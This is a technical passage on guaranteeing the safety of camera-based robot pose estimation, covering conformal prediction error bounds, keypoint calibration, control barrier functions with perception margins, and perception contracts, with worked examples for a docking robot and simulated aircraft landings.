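For the cap and the box, the fit check alone hardly helped, because a wrong pose can fit an ambiguous scan. Using both checks removed every error but also rejected most of the correct poses. Judging by the percentages, there appear to have been about 50 scans per object, so each 100% is based on only 11 to 21 cases. The average distance can also be small when a small part, such as a handle, is badly misplaced. The theorem's worst-case distance would include that error.

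The theorem assumes that each chosen group of keypoints determines the pose. Talak and colleagues chose the groups by hand because proving this property is hard, so the guarantee depends on their judgement.

### What an optimality proof can still catch

Optimality certificates remove one source of error. In the room scans, TEASER++'s certified answers were correct more often than its answers overall, because certification rejected many wrong ones. A robot that receives no certificate can restart the solver from another pose or wait for the next image.

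The lower bound on the fitting error can also expose bad keypoints. Suppose the network normally places each of the panel's four corners within one pixel of its true location. The true pose then has a total squared reprojection error of at most 4, and the best fit's error can be no larger. If the lower bound is 9, at least one corner is off by more than a pixel, or the camera calibration or the panel's dimensions are wrong. Without a lower bound, a high error is ambiguous, because the solver might have stopped too early. This test would not catch the border error, where the wrong corners fit a pose perfectly, but it would often catch a single misplaced corner.

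## Bounding the error from labelled calibration images

Unlike the methods described so far, conformal prediction can bound a keypoint network's error on an ordinary new photograph. It uses the network's errors on labelled images, and the bound holds with a chosen probability.

### From measured errors to a bound

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. The version that robotics papers use is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out in four steps:

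1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training the network.
2. Give each image a score that grows as the estimate gets further from the label.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new image, return the set of all values whose score would be at most q.

Suppose an engineer wants a 90% bound on the error in the docking robot's distance estimate, so α = 0.1. The engineer takes 200 photographs at known distances and records the size of the error in each. The rank of the error to use is (200 + 1) × 0.9 = 180.9, rounded up to 181. If the 181st smallest error is 24 mm, the set for a new image runs from 24 mm below the estimate to 24 mm above it.

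The proof that this works ranks the new image's score with the 200 calibration scores, although nobody can compute the new score without the true distance. If the images are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks. If its rank is 181 or lower, at most 180 calibration scores are below it, so it cannot exceed the 181st smallest calibration score, and the set contains the true distance. The chance of this is at least 181/201, or 90.05%. The 180th score would not be enough, because 180/201 is only 89.6%.

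The proof does not depend on the network's accuracy. A poor network makes large calibration errors, which raise the threshold and widen the set, but the coverage stays the same. The engineer has to choose the network and the score function before looking at the calibration scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues set an exercise on breaking this rule. If the engineer calibrates two networks and keeps whichever had the smaller error on those same images, the guarantee no longer applies, because part of that network's advantage may be luck.

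### How many images calibration needs

The required rank cannot be larger than n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. Nine images are enough for α = 0.1. For α = 0.001 the engineer needs at least 999, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the largest error. With 998, the only set with guaranteed coverage contains every possible value. The docking robot's target of one failure in 50,000 images, which would cover a whole approach, requires at least 49,999 labelled images.

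Even when n is large enough, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Two engineers with different calibration images will get different thresholds, and so different coverage on future images, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. If the images are independent and no scores tie, the coverage follows a Beta distribution. With 200 images and α = 0.1, its standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points, and 47% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. With 1,000 images, the number Angelopoulos and Bates recommend for most purposes, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%.

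An engineer who wants more confidence in one calibration can choose a higher threshold. With 200 images, using the 188th smallest score instead of the 181st reduces the chance that coverage falls below 90% from 47% to about 3%.

This variation is more serious when α is small. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.001, the actual miss rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%.

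### Bounding all the keypoints at once

A pose needs more than a bound on distance. Yang and Pavone (CVPR 2023) calibrate the keypoints and then work out which poses they allow.

For each keypoint in a calibration image, the method multiplies the distance in pixels between the detected and true keypoints by the heatmap's score at the detected pixel. The product is large when a confident detection is far from the true keypoint. The image's score is the largest of these products. Suppose the docking panel's four corners have errors of 2, 1, 5 and 1.5 pixels and peak heatmap scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.20. The products are 0.60, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.30, so the image's score is 0.60.

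If the calibrated threshold q is also 0.60, every true keypoint in a new image should lie within a disk of radius 0.60 / p pixels around the detected one, where p is the peak score of its heatmap. A corner with a sharp peak of 0.30 gets a radius of 2 pixels, and one with a blurred peak of 0.05 gets 12. A second version of the score uses the spread of the 100 highest-scoring pixels and produces ellipses instead of disks.

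Because the score depends on the worst keypoint, one badly detected keypoint can raise the threshold and enlarge all the disks. Yang and Pavone prove that shrinking large errors, the usual remedy in robust statistics, does not help here. Applying the same increasing function to every keypoint's product leaves the order of the image scores unchanged, so the disks do not change.

### From disks to a set of poses

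The disks define the set of all poses that put the object in front of the camera and project every 3D keypoint into its disk. This set contains the true pose if and only if every disk contains its true keypoint, so the pose set has the same coverage as the disks.

Suppose the docking panel faces the camera, appears 40 pixels wide, and has a disk of radius 2 pixels around each corner. Its width in the image is then between 36 and 44 pixels, and its distance is between 120/44 = 2.73 m and 120/36 = 3.33 m. If the estimate is 3.00 m, the worst-case error is 33 cm.

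To estimate a six-dimensional pose, Yang and Pavone's software repeatedly picks a random point in each of three disks, computes the poses that match those points, and keeps any that project every keypoint into its disk. A thousand tries usually yield about 100 valid poses, which the software averages. It then looks for the pose in the full set farthest from the average, once for rotation and once for position. This problem is not convex, so the software uses a semidefinite relaxation like those in the previous section. The relaxation can overstate the worst-case error but never understate it.

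How loose the bound is depends on the order of the relaxation, which sets how many products of unknowns the relaxation includes. The first-order version took about 0.1 seconds, but at 90% coverage it never gave Yang and Pavone a rotation bound below 100°. The second-order version took about 8 seconds and was nearly exact on 99% of 8,784 test problems.

The set can also be empty, meaning no pose fits all the disks. Either some disk has missed its keypoint, or the camera calibration or object model is wrong. An empty set is one of the few signs of a miss that the robot can detect, because a set that excludes the true pose usually still contains other poses.

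### What Yang and Pavone measured

Yang and Pavone calibrated on 200 photographs from LM-O, a set of 1,214 photographs of eight objects on a table, and tested on all 1,214. For each object, the pose set contained the labelled pose in about 90% of images with α = 0.1 and about 60% with α = 0.4, generally to within five percentage points. Testing on the calibration images moves the measured coverage somewhat towards its target, because the threshold is chosen to fit at least 90% of them when α = 0.1.

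Whenever the set contained the labelled pose, the worst-case bound was larger than the actual error, as it must be. Many of the bounds were fairly tight, particularly with α = 0.4, but others reached 180°. Most of the 180° bounds came from one object, an egg box, whose labels are probably inconsistent because annotators treated it as symmetric. Calibration had to make the disks large enough to contain these labels, so the egg box's disks were about ten times larger than those of the other objects. Yang and Pavone see this as an advantage, because a user would notice the large uncertainty. However, the uncertainty may come mainly from the labels and not from the network.

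The average pose was about as accurate as those of comparable methods. When the object's true bounding box was supplied, the pose's keypoints were on average within 5 pixels of the labelled ones in 67% to 71% of images, compared with 61% for PVNet, an established keypoint network. With boxes from an object detector, which is closer to what a robot would have, the average pose met the same threshold in 57% to 62% of images.

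### One ellipsoid, computed faster

Eight seconds per image is too slow for most robots, and a single worst-case distance describes a sphere, which fits a camera's errors poorly. Shaikewitz and colleagues address both problems in a 2026 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*. Their method, SLUE (S-Lemma Uncertainty Estimation), encloses the pose set in one ellipsoid that covers rotation and position together.

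Each condition on the pose, such as a keypoint falling inside its region, becomes an inequality gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where x lists the pose numbers. The ellipsoid is another inequality, e(x) ≤ 0. SLUE looks for multipliers λᵢ, none of them negative, such that

e(x) ≤ λ₁g₁(x) + λ₂g₂(x) + … for every x

For any pose in the set, every gᵢ(x) is zero or negative, so the right-hand side is too. Therefore e(x) ≤ 0, and the pose lies in the ellipsoid. Further terms represent the equations a matrix must satisfy to be a rotation. Finding the smallest ellipsoid for which such multipliers exist is a convex problem. SLUE also uses squares in place of disks, because squares give linear inequalities, which are quicker to handle.

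On LM-O, the first-order version took 39 ms per image. Yang and Pavone's first-order method, rewritten in a faster programming language for the comparison, took 238 ms. The second-order versions took 0.55 and 3.7 seconds, respectively. Keypoint detection took another 49 ms, so a robot using the 39 ms version could process about 11 images a second.

The fast first-order version gives much looser bounds than the second-order version. The median position ellipsoid on LM-O had a volume of 2.7 litres at first order and 0.29 litres at second order. For a remote-controlled car filmed from a drone, the figures were 154 and 9.7 litres. A sphere of 9.7 litres has a radius of 13 cm, and an ellipsoid of the same volume extends farther than that along the line of sight. In one photograph of a toy duck, the first-order ellipsoid reached all the way back to the camera.

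SLUE's advantage over earlier methods is in position, as its second-order rotation bounds were roughly comparable to theirs. The versions that represent rotation as a matrix, including the fast one, compute the rotation error from its sine. Since 170° has the same sine as 10°, their rotation bounds hold only if the estimated orientation is within 90° of the true one. An estimator that confuses the two ends of a satellite violates this condition.

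### Ten bounds at 90% do not make one bound at 90%

Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrate a separate threshold for each keypoint. Each square then has 90% coverage, but the pose set contains the true pose only if all the squares contain their keypoints.

If each of ten keypoints falls within its error bound on 90% of images, all ten do so together on only about 35% of images (0.9¹⁰) when their misses are independent. When the misses are dependent, the joint figure can fall to 0%. For example, out of 1,000 images, the first keypoint could miss on images 1 to 100, the second on images 101 to 200, and so on, so that every image contains a miss. The joint figure reaches 90% only if the keypoints always miss together.

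The measured coverage with α = 0.1 and α = 0.4 was as follows.

| Data | α | Individual keypoints | Pose set | First-order ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car filmed from a drone | 0.1 | 90.9% | 56.5% | 86.5% |
| LM-O | 0.1 | 90.7% | 68.5% | 91.1% |
| YCB-Video | 0.1 | 93.0% | 72.9% | 90.9% |
| Car filmed from a drone | 0.4 | 58.3% | 5.6% | 19.5% |
| LM-O | 0.4 | 60.2% | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| YCB-Video | 0.4 | 47.4% | 5.4% | 20.2% |

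The car has seven keypoints. If their misses were independent, its pose set would contain the true pose about 51% of the time. The measured rate is 56.5%, which suggests that the misses are only weakly correlated.

The ellipsoids with α = 0.1 came close to 90% coverage because they are larger than the pose sets they enclose. Shaikewitz and colleagues call the match a coincidence, and it disappears with α = 0.4. Computing tighter ellipsoids would lower the coverage, because they would leave out more of the extra space that happened to contain the true pose.

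The analysis by Shaikewitz and colleagues does not contradict Yang and Pavone's guarantee, although they say it contradicts the claim that the pose set has the same coverage as the keypoints. The two papers calibrate differently. Yang and Pavone score each image by its worst keypoint. That score is below the threshold exactly when every keypoint's product is below it, so a single rank argument covers all the keypoints together, however their misses depend on one another. Yang and Pavone measured pose coverage of about 90%, which is consistent with this.

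Covering all the keypoints at once requires larger regions. If the regions for ten keypoints miss independently, each must contain its keypoint 98.95% of the time for all ten to do so 90% of the time. If pixel errors followed a bell curve in each direction, the disks would need to be about 1.4 times as wide as disks with 90% coverage, and wider still if large errors were more common than that. The volumes reported for SLUE therefore understate the size of an ellipsoid with a real 90% guarantee.

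An engineer can combine the two methods. SLUE's ellipsoid step accepts any set of keypoint regions, so it can use squares calibrated with a worst-keypoint score, and their joint coverage carries over to the ellipsoid. Alternatively, the engineer can keep separate thresholds but calibrate each of the ten keypoints at α = 0.01. The probability that at least one keypoint falls outside its region is then at most 10%, however the keypoint errors depend on one another. This needs at least 99 calibration images, and with 200 the threshold for each keypoint is its 199th smallest score.

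### An average over images

Suppose the docking robot's 200 calibration distances are spread evenly from 0.3 to 3 m, and every estimate has the same one-pixel error in the panel's width. The distance error at z metres is then z²/120 metres. The 90% threshold is about 62 mm, the error at 2.73 m, so the bound holds for every image taken closer than that and fails for every image taken farther away. Coverage is 90%, as the theorem guarantees, but a robot that starts its approach at 3 m has no valid bound until it is within 2.73 m.

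The engineer can fix this case with a score that divides each error by the square of the estimated distance, so that the bound widens with distance as the errors do. Yang and Pavone divide by the heatmap's peak score for a similar reason, but this helps only if blurred heatmaps have larger errors.

Another remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of image. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives 90% coverage within each group. With 170 daylight, 22 dusk and 8 night images, the dusk threshold is the 21st smallest of the 22 dusk scores. The night group needs at least nine images for a finite threshold, so its set must contain every pose. The robot must also be able to assign a new image to a group without knowing the true pose, so images can be grouped by brightness or estimated distance, but not by true distance.

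*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that no useful method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual image, rather than on average over a group, without assumptions about how the data arise. A new photograph will almost never match a calibration photograph pixel for pixel, so the calibration data contain no direct evidence about the error on that exact image. A method could ignore the image and return all possible poses with 90% probability and an empty set otherwise. It would have 90% coverage for every image, but it would be useless for estimating the pose.

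Average coverage is a particular problem if the robot acts only when its bound is small. Suppose half of all images have small pose sets, and the network's misses are mostly confident mistakes, which produce small disks. All the misses might then fall in that half, and coverage would be 80% on the images the robot acts on. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage separately for small and large sets. If coverage is uneven, the engineer can group the calibration images by the network's confidence.

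Some reported gaps of this kind result partly from how the hard frames are defined. In *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation*, Pathak and Seifi (2026) studied cameras worn by people in kitchens. A single threshold gave about 90% coverage overall but only about 60% on the hardest quarter of frames, defined as those with the largest errors. A single threshold misses exactly the frames with the largest errors, so if 10% of all frames miss, they all fall in that quarter, and coverage there has to be 15/25, or 60%.

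To improve coverage on difficult frames, they trained a small network to predict each frame's difficulty from the camera's recent motion, and scaled the bound accordingly. On people whose recordings they had not used for training or calibration, coverage on the hardest quarter of frames rose from 73–78% to 88–93%, while overall coverage stayed at about 93–95%. They tested this only on a simple predictor that assumes the camera moves at constant velocity.

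### Frames from a moving robot

At 30 frames a second with α = 0.1, the bound fails on three frames a second on average. These failures tend to come in runs, so the 30 expected in ten seconds could all fall within one second while the sun reflects off the panel. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel half a metre in that time without a valid bound.

Yang and Pavone warn that exchangeability typically fails when the calibration images come from a single video, because the frames are correlated. They argue that LM-O avoids this problem because its creators divided the space of viewpoints into equal pieces and took at most one photograph from each.

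In the drone experiment, Shaikewitz and colleagues drew 200 calibration frames at random from one recording and tested on the rest. Random selection makes the two groups exchangeable only as samples of that recording. Many test frames were probably close in time to a calibration frame, so the measured 90.9% keypoint coverage is evidence about other frames of the same recording, not about a drive on another day.

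A calibration video recorded just before the robot needs the bound can still work well. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) simulated errors that each depended on the previous t values. The loss of coverage appeared to be proportional to t/n, where n is the number of calibration values, and they proved a bound that explains this for a broad class of processes. If a camera's errors are related for about 30 frames (one second), t/n is 0.15 for a 200-frame calibration video and less than 0.002 for a ten-minute video of 18,000 frames. This result concerns only the chance of a miss on the next frame, so misses can still come in runs.

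As mentioned earlier, a bound that must hold throughout an approach can be calibrated on the largest error in each recorded approach. A 99% guarantee then requires at least 99 recorded approaches, however many frames each contains. The recordings must vary in the same way as future approaches do, so 99 runs on one afternoon would not be enough.

Exchangeability can also break if the calibration images are synthetic or come from another site, and coverage can then drop on the robot's own images ("What happens when real images differ from the calibration images"). The robot can also shift the distribution of its images, because its controller uses the estimates to decide where the camera goes next ("Designing a controller that tolerates the certified error").

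### Statistical bounds and worst-case proofs

The main advantage of conformal prediction is that it has few requirements. It works with a network of any size or design, for any object with a 3D model and labelled images. It covers lens blur, clutter and glare to the extent that they appear in the calibration images, without anyone having to describe them with a formula. If the engineer calibrates on the robot's own computer with its final software, the measured errors also include the effects of rounding and image resizing, which network verifiers usually leave out.

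A conformal bound gives a weaker guarantee than a worst-case proof. The proof holds for every image that meets its conditions, however rare, while a conformal bound may fail on a tenth of images, usually without warning. The number of labelled images needed grows quickly as the allowed miss rate falls, and a rate of one in ten million would need almost ten million. Conformal bounds also do not cover scenes that someone has deliberately altered to mislead the network, because images of those scenes are not exchangeable with ordinary ones. A worst-case proof does cover deliberate changes, as long as they stay within its conditions.

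Worst-case proofs also rely on measurements. Ladner and colleagues, for example, set their noise budget for real images by experiment. In practice, both approaches assume that future images will resemble earlier ones. A worst-case proof concentrates this assumption in a few physical limits, which an engineer can sometimes justify from the sensor's design. A conformal bound instead depends on the whole mix of images staying the same, and a new site or season can change that mix.

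An engineer can use conformal prediction to set such a limit. The score for each labelled image is the number of pixels that are lit in it but not in the ideal image at the labelled pose. Images with missing target pixels get an infinite score, because the method assumes that no target pixels are missing. If the 181st smallest of 200 scores is 2,400 pixels, a noise budget of 2,400 will be enough for at least 90% of new images on average. Whenever the budget is enough, the computed set will contain the true pose.

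## Designing a controller that tolerates the certified error

A bound on pose error supports a claim about safety only when a controller uses it to choose commands. Suppose another vehicle is using the socket, and the docking robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from the panel until that vehicle leaves. The camera is at the very front of the robot, so a distance of zero means contact. Whether the robot keeps its distance depends on the error bound, the rule that sets its speed, and how well the engineers' model describes its motion.

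### Turning a distance limit into a speed limit

A control barrier function is a function h of the robot's state that is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the waiting robot, h = d − 0.5, where d is the true distance in metres. The controller may let h fall, but only at a limited rate:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

Under this condition, h never drops below h₀e^(−γt), where h₀ is its starting value and t is time. If the robot starts in a safe state, this lower bound shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so the robot stays safe. The constant γ sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary of the safe set.

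When the robot drives straight at the panel with speed v, h falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − 0.5). With γ = 1 per second, the robot may travel at up to 2.5 m/s when it is 3 m away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away, and it has to stop at 0.5 m.

Engineers usually apply the condition as a filter on the planner's commands. The filter passes on each command that meets the condition and replaces any other with the closest command that does.

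### Adding a margin for perception error

The robot does not know d. It has an estimate d̂, and a certificate that limits the error to ε. The true distance could be as small as d̂ − ε, so the safe rule is

v ≤ γ(d̂ − 0.5 − ε)

An ε of 0.1 m covers a one-pixel error at 3 m (75 mm) plus the tolerances on focal length and panel width (22 mm). The robot may then drive at 2.4 m/s when the estimated distance is 3 m and at 0.4 m/s when it is 1 m. It stops when the estimate is 0.6 m, so the panel is then between 0.5 and 0.7 m away.

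Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derived the margin for a much wider class of robots. They write the rate of change of h as A(x) + B(x)·u, where x is the state and u the command. A(x) is the rate at which h changes without any command, and B(x) describes how strongly each command affects it. The safety condition at the true state is

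A(x) + B(x)·u + γh(x) ≥ 0

The controller can evaluate the left-hand side only at the estimate x̂, which may be up to ε away from x. Suppose that A, B and γh change by at most L_A, L_B and L_h per unit of change in the state. Moving from x̂ to x can then lower the left-hand side by at most ε(L_A + L_h + L_B‖u‖), where ‖u‖ is the size of the command. The true state therefore meets the condition whenever

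A(x̂) + B(x̂)·u + γh(x̂) ≥ ε(L_A + L_h + L_B‖u‖)

For the waiting robot, A is 0, B is −1 everywhere and L_h is γ, which gives the speed rule above. The term with L_B matters when the effect of a command depends on the state. For example, if the robot approaches at an angle θ to the straight line, it closes the gap at v cos θ. An error in θ then makes the calculated closing speed wrong by an amount that grows with v, so larger commands need a larger margin.

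According to the theorem of Dean and colleagues, a sufficiently smooth controller that always obeys this condition keeps the robot in the safe set. The theorem requires the error to stay within ε throughout that set and a suitable command to exist for every estimate the robot might receive there. It also requires each sensor reading to correspond to exactly one state, which a symmetric panel would violate. ε may differ from image to image, so a controller can use a bound that tightens as the robot gets closer.

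The theorem takes ε as given, and Santa Cruz and colleagues point out that controllers of this type generally do the same. The methods in the earlier sections can provide ε, and the theorem then holds under the same conditions as the certificate.

Dean and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse to find the largest error the controller can tolerate in each state. They assume that a learned estimator's error shrinks as the number of training examples near a state grows, which suggests collecting more training images in states where the tolerable error is small.

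The tests used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, with limits on its tilt and rate of tilt. The first test shifted the measured tilt by a constant 0.2, equal to the error bound ε. In the second, a simple learned model, trained on 800 images with noisy labels, estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a virtual camera at 15 frames per second. In both tests, an ordinary control barrier function let the Segway leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust version kept it inside from the same starting state.

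Each test compared single runs. Dean and colleagues estimated L_A, L_B and L_h from slopes between neighbouring points on a grid, which can miss steeper slopes in between. The largest estimation error on the safe camera run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run even though it ended well.

### When the error exceeds the bound

Suppose something outside the certificate makes the estimate too long by b, so that d̂ = d + b. A robot that drives as fast as its rule allows then moves at γ(d + b − 0.5 − ε). This exceeds the safe speed, γ(d − 0.5), as soon as b exceeds ε. If the overestimate persists, the robot comes to rest at a true distance of

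d = 0.5 + ε − b

With ε = 0.1 m, an overestimate of b = 0.2 m brings the robot to rest 0.4 m from the panel, 10 cm closer than the limit allows. At b = 0.6 m, which is 0.5 + ε, it comes to rest at the panel itself. With a larger overestimate, it hits the panel at a speed of γ(b − 0.6).

The mistaken border from the section on geometric solvers makes every distance look a third too long, but it does less damage here because the error shrinks as the robot approaches. The robot stops when the estimate reaches 0.6 m, at a true distance of 0.45 m, which is 5 cm past the limit.

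Short-lived errors matter most close to the panel. If the pose estimator overestimates the distance by 0.6 m for one second, starting when the robot is 3 m away, the robot is still 1.1 m from the panel when the error ends and can slow down normally. If the same error starts when the robot is waiting at 0.6 m, the robot crosses the 0.5 m limit after 0.18 seconds, about five frames at 30 frames per second, and is 22 cm from the panel after the full second. When a conformal bound's misses occur in consecutive frames, its average coverage therefore greatly understates the danger near the limit.

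Underestimates only make the robot stop early, so an engineer who needs just this one limit can calibrate on the signed error d̂ − d instead of its absolute value. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the 90% threshold falls from 1.64 to 1.28 standard deviations, which shrinks the margin by about a fifth.

### Narrowing the estimate with motion

The margin above uses one image at a time. A set-based observer also uses information about the robot's motion. It keeps a set of states that must contain the true one, shifts and enlarges this set to account for the motion, and then intersects it with the set of states consistent with the next image.

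Suppose the robot is 3 m from the panel and the first image gives 3.04 m, give or take 10 cm, which puts the distance between 2.94 and 3.14 m. The robot drives half a metre, and its wheel sensors measure this to within 1 cm, so the distance is now between 2.43 and 2.65 m. A second image gives 2.44 m, give or take 8 cm, which puts the distance between 2.36 and 2.52 m. Only distances from 2.43 to 2.52 m fit both ranges. This range is 9 cm wide, compared with 16 cm from the second image alone, and the speed limit rises from 1.86 to 1.93 m/s because the panel cannot be closer than 2.43 m.

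As with a single image, an empty set means that some assumption has failed. With the border error, the estimate at a true distance of 2 m is 2.67 m, give or take 8 cm. After half a metre of driving, the observer expects a distance between 2.08 and 2.26 m, but the new image gives 2.00 m, give or take 5 cm. These ranges do not overlap, which reveals an error that fitted each image perfectly on its own. The test would not detect a constant overestimate, which shifts both ranges by the same amount.

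Intersection works best with worst-case sets. With conformal sets, the intersection contains the true state only if every set in the sequence does, which again raises the problem of combining many 90% guarantees. The set can also miss the true state if the wheels slip by more than the assumed centimetre.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), a network trained on labelled data maps each observation to the set of states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest state in that set. The method does not intersect sets from different observations. For the waiting robot, the riskiest state would be the one with the shortest distance, d̂ − ε, so the method reduces to the rule above.

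Miao and colleagues tested the correction in simulated cruise control, where a car has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle in front, under various weather conditions. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system had been unsafe, the correction made 33 safe. They attribute the other 12 failures to sets that did not fully match the network's actual errors. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) takes a similar approach, in which a learned map gives the possible error for each perceived value and the controller compensates for it.

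### Stating what perception has to deliver

Engineers can also start from the controller and work out how much estimation error it can tolerate safely. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) calls this tolerance a perception contract. For each true state, the contract specifies a set of estimates that the controller can act on while keeping the system within a chosen set of safe states, called the invariant.

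Suppose the waiting robot updates its speed every 0.1 seconds and uses v = d̂ − 0.6. After one update its distance is d − 0.1(d̂ − 0.6), which stays at or above 0.5 m as long as

d̂ ≤ 0.6 + 10(d − 0.5)

At the limit, the estimate may be at most 0.1 m too long. At 1 m it may be up to 4.6 m too long, because one bad command lasting a tenth of a second cannot move the robot the remaining half metre to the limit. A single ε for all distances would require far more accuracy at 1 m. The contract can allow this much error only because the modelled robot can change its speed instantly.

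The safety proof has two parts. First, a solver or verifier uses the equations of motion, and no images, to check that the robot and its controller together stay in the invariant whenever the estimates satisfy the contract. Second, engineers have to show that the perception system satisfies the contract. For a real camera, they can only test this. Astorga and colleagues stress that nobody can prove it formally, because no formal description exists of which images correspond to which true states.

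Their software finds a contract automatically. A learning program proposes one as a decision tree that includes the estimates the network made on labelled images. A solver then looks for an estimate that the tree allows but that would break the invariant. If the solver finds one, the learning program uses it as a counterexample and proposes another tree.

Choosing the invariant takes care. For a lane-keeping car, Astorga and colleagues first required every step to bring the car closer to the centre line. Near the centre, a tiny error can steer the car the wrong way and break this rule, although the car is in no danger. Relaxing the rule there removed the problem.

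With the relaxed invariant and a range of speeds, the software found contracts for all 40 regions of position and heading that the team examined. In ten of these regions, some of the network's estimates broke the invariant, and the contract covers only the rest. The team then ran 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds and checked each estimate against contracts of this kind. The contracts classified about 99.9% of the estimates correctly in regions where all the training estimates had been safe, and 80% to 89% in the other regions. The proof gives no protection when an estimate breaks its contract, and the network's estimates were sometimes so wrong that the controller steered the car off the road.

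### Contracts for landing an aircraft

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a landing system that estimates the aircraft's pose from runway keypoints with PnP. The simulated aircraft starts 2.3 km from touchdown and 120 m up, and must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway.

Li and colleagues' contract is a ball of estimates around a predicted centre, with a radius that depends on the aircraft's state. They learned the centre and radius from 40,000 simulated images, aiming for a ball that contains at least 90% of the estimates. They then computed the reachable set, which here means every position the aircraft could reach if all its estimates stayed inside the balls. Where this set left the corridor, the software divided the starting positions into smaller groups and discarded the lighting conditions in which perception was worst.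 After 12 rounds, the reachable set fitted inside the corridor.

The set of lighting conditions that remained had an irregular shape. Perception failed in some scenes with nearly normal background light because a low sun, 14° to 23° from the runway direction in the simulation, made the runway too bright. It worked with the sun at the same angle when the background light was dimmer.

The team then simulated 30 landings under the approved conditions, and all stayed in the corridor. Eight of ten more landings, simulated under conditions the software had discarded, left the corridor. The approved range therefore marks a real boundary, which the method found without anyone specifying in advance how light affects the network.

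The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The proof assumes that every estimate lies inside its ball, but only 92.4% of the sampled estimates did. In the 30 landings, 98.6% did, which left about 14 estimates per landing outside. One landing also left the computed reachable set. All 30 landings succeeded despite these misses, but the proof does not explain why. Thirty successes are also consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

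For a racing drone with a different perception method, Li and colleagues had to lower the target to 70%. All 20 flights in the approved fog and light conditions succeeded, while 19 of the 20 flights outside those conditions failed.

A later version, *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), proves that the aircraft converges to within 3.6 m of its planned path, rather than only that it stays in a corridor. It uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the path that must keep falling until the aircraft is close enough. The method found approved conditions both for simulated images and for Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare with varying light and snow. This proof also needs every estimate to satisfy the contract, but the learning step still guarantees this for only a chosen proportion of them.

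### The controller changes the images

A controller determines where the camera goes, and so which images the network receives. An error bound calibrated under one controller applies to the images that controller produces. A less cautious controller may blur the images by moving faster, or stop at places the first one never reached. The new images are then not exchangeable with the calibration images, even if the panel, the room and the lighting are the same.

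*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) gives an example with a car and a pedestrian. Pedestrians cross differently in front of a slow car than in front of an accelerating one, so data collected with the slow car cannot calibrate predictions for the accelerating one. Recalibrating changes the safety margin, which changes how the car drives and therefore how pedestrians behave.

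Perception has the same circular dependence, because the margin determines the controller, the controller determines the images, and the images determine the errors used to set the margin. None of the landing and cruise-control studies above resolves this dependence with a guarantee. The closest result concerns error in the model of how the robot moves, rather than perception error. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) begin by showing how badly a one-time calibration can fail.

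In their example, a vehicle must keep its position x at or above zero, but its engineers have the direction of the controls backwards. The model predicts a velocity of u, but the true velocity is −(1 + x)u. The first controller always commands u = −0.3. The model predicts motion towards the limit, but the real vehicle moves away from it, so every run is safe.

A conformal bound on the model's error is about 1.34 at α = 0.1. The engineers add this as a margin, and the new controller commands a strong push away from the limit. Because the controls are reversed, the push drives the vehicle toward the limit, and it crosses within two seconds in every run. The bound was valid for the first controller, but the error always exceeds it under the second.

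The remedy is to change the controller in steps and to include an allowance for each change in the margin. At each step, the current controller drives several runs, and a conformal threshold q is computed from the largest error in each run. The next margin must be at least q plus the most that the change in controller could increase the error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues bound that increase by κ times the change in margin. Suppose κ is 0.3, the current margin is 100 and the new threshold is 60. The next margin is then about 69, which is the threshold of 60 plus an allowance of about 9 for the change of 31 in margin.

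With a chosen confidence in the calibration data, say 95%, at least 90% of runs then stay safe from start to finish. The guarantee rests on several conditions:

- In every round, the runs are independent and start from the same distribution of positions.
- The engineers know limits on how fast the true motion changes with the state and the command, although they do not know the true motion itself.
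- Each run has a fixed length. The computed limit on error growth rises exponentially with that length.
- The controller can always find a command that meets the condition with the enlarged margin.

The stepwise method also needs κ to be below one third for its margins to be sure of settling close to a final value.

In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the method's margin covered the model error in 99.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. A margin calibrated once covered it in 66.8% of runs, and one recalibrated each round without the extra allowance covered it in 87.2%. Ignoring the shift therefore made the bounds invalid, but in this maze none of the three controllers collided.

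Applying the method to cameras would require a bound on how much the pose error can grow when the robot takes a slightly different path. Such a bound is hard to establish for a keypoint network because its detected keypoints can jump after a tiny movement.

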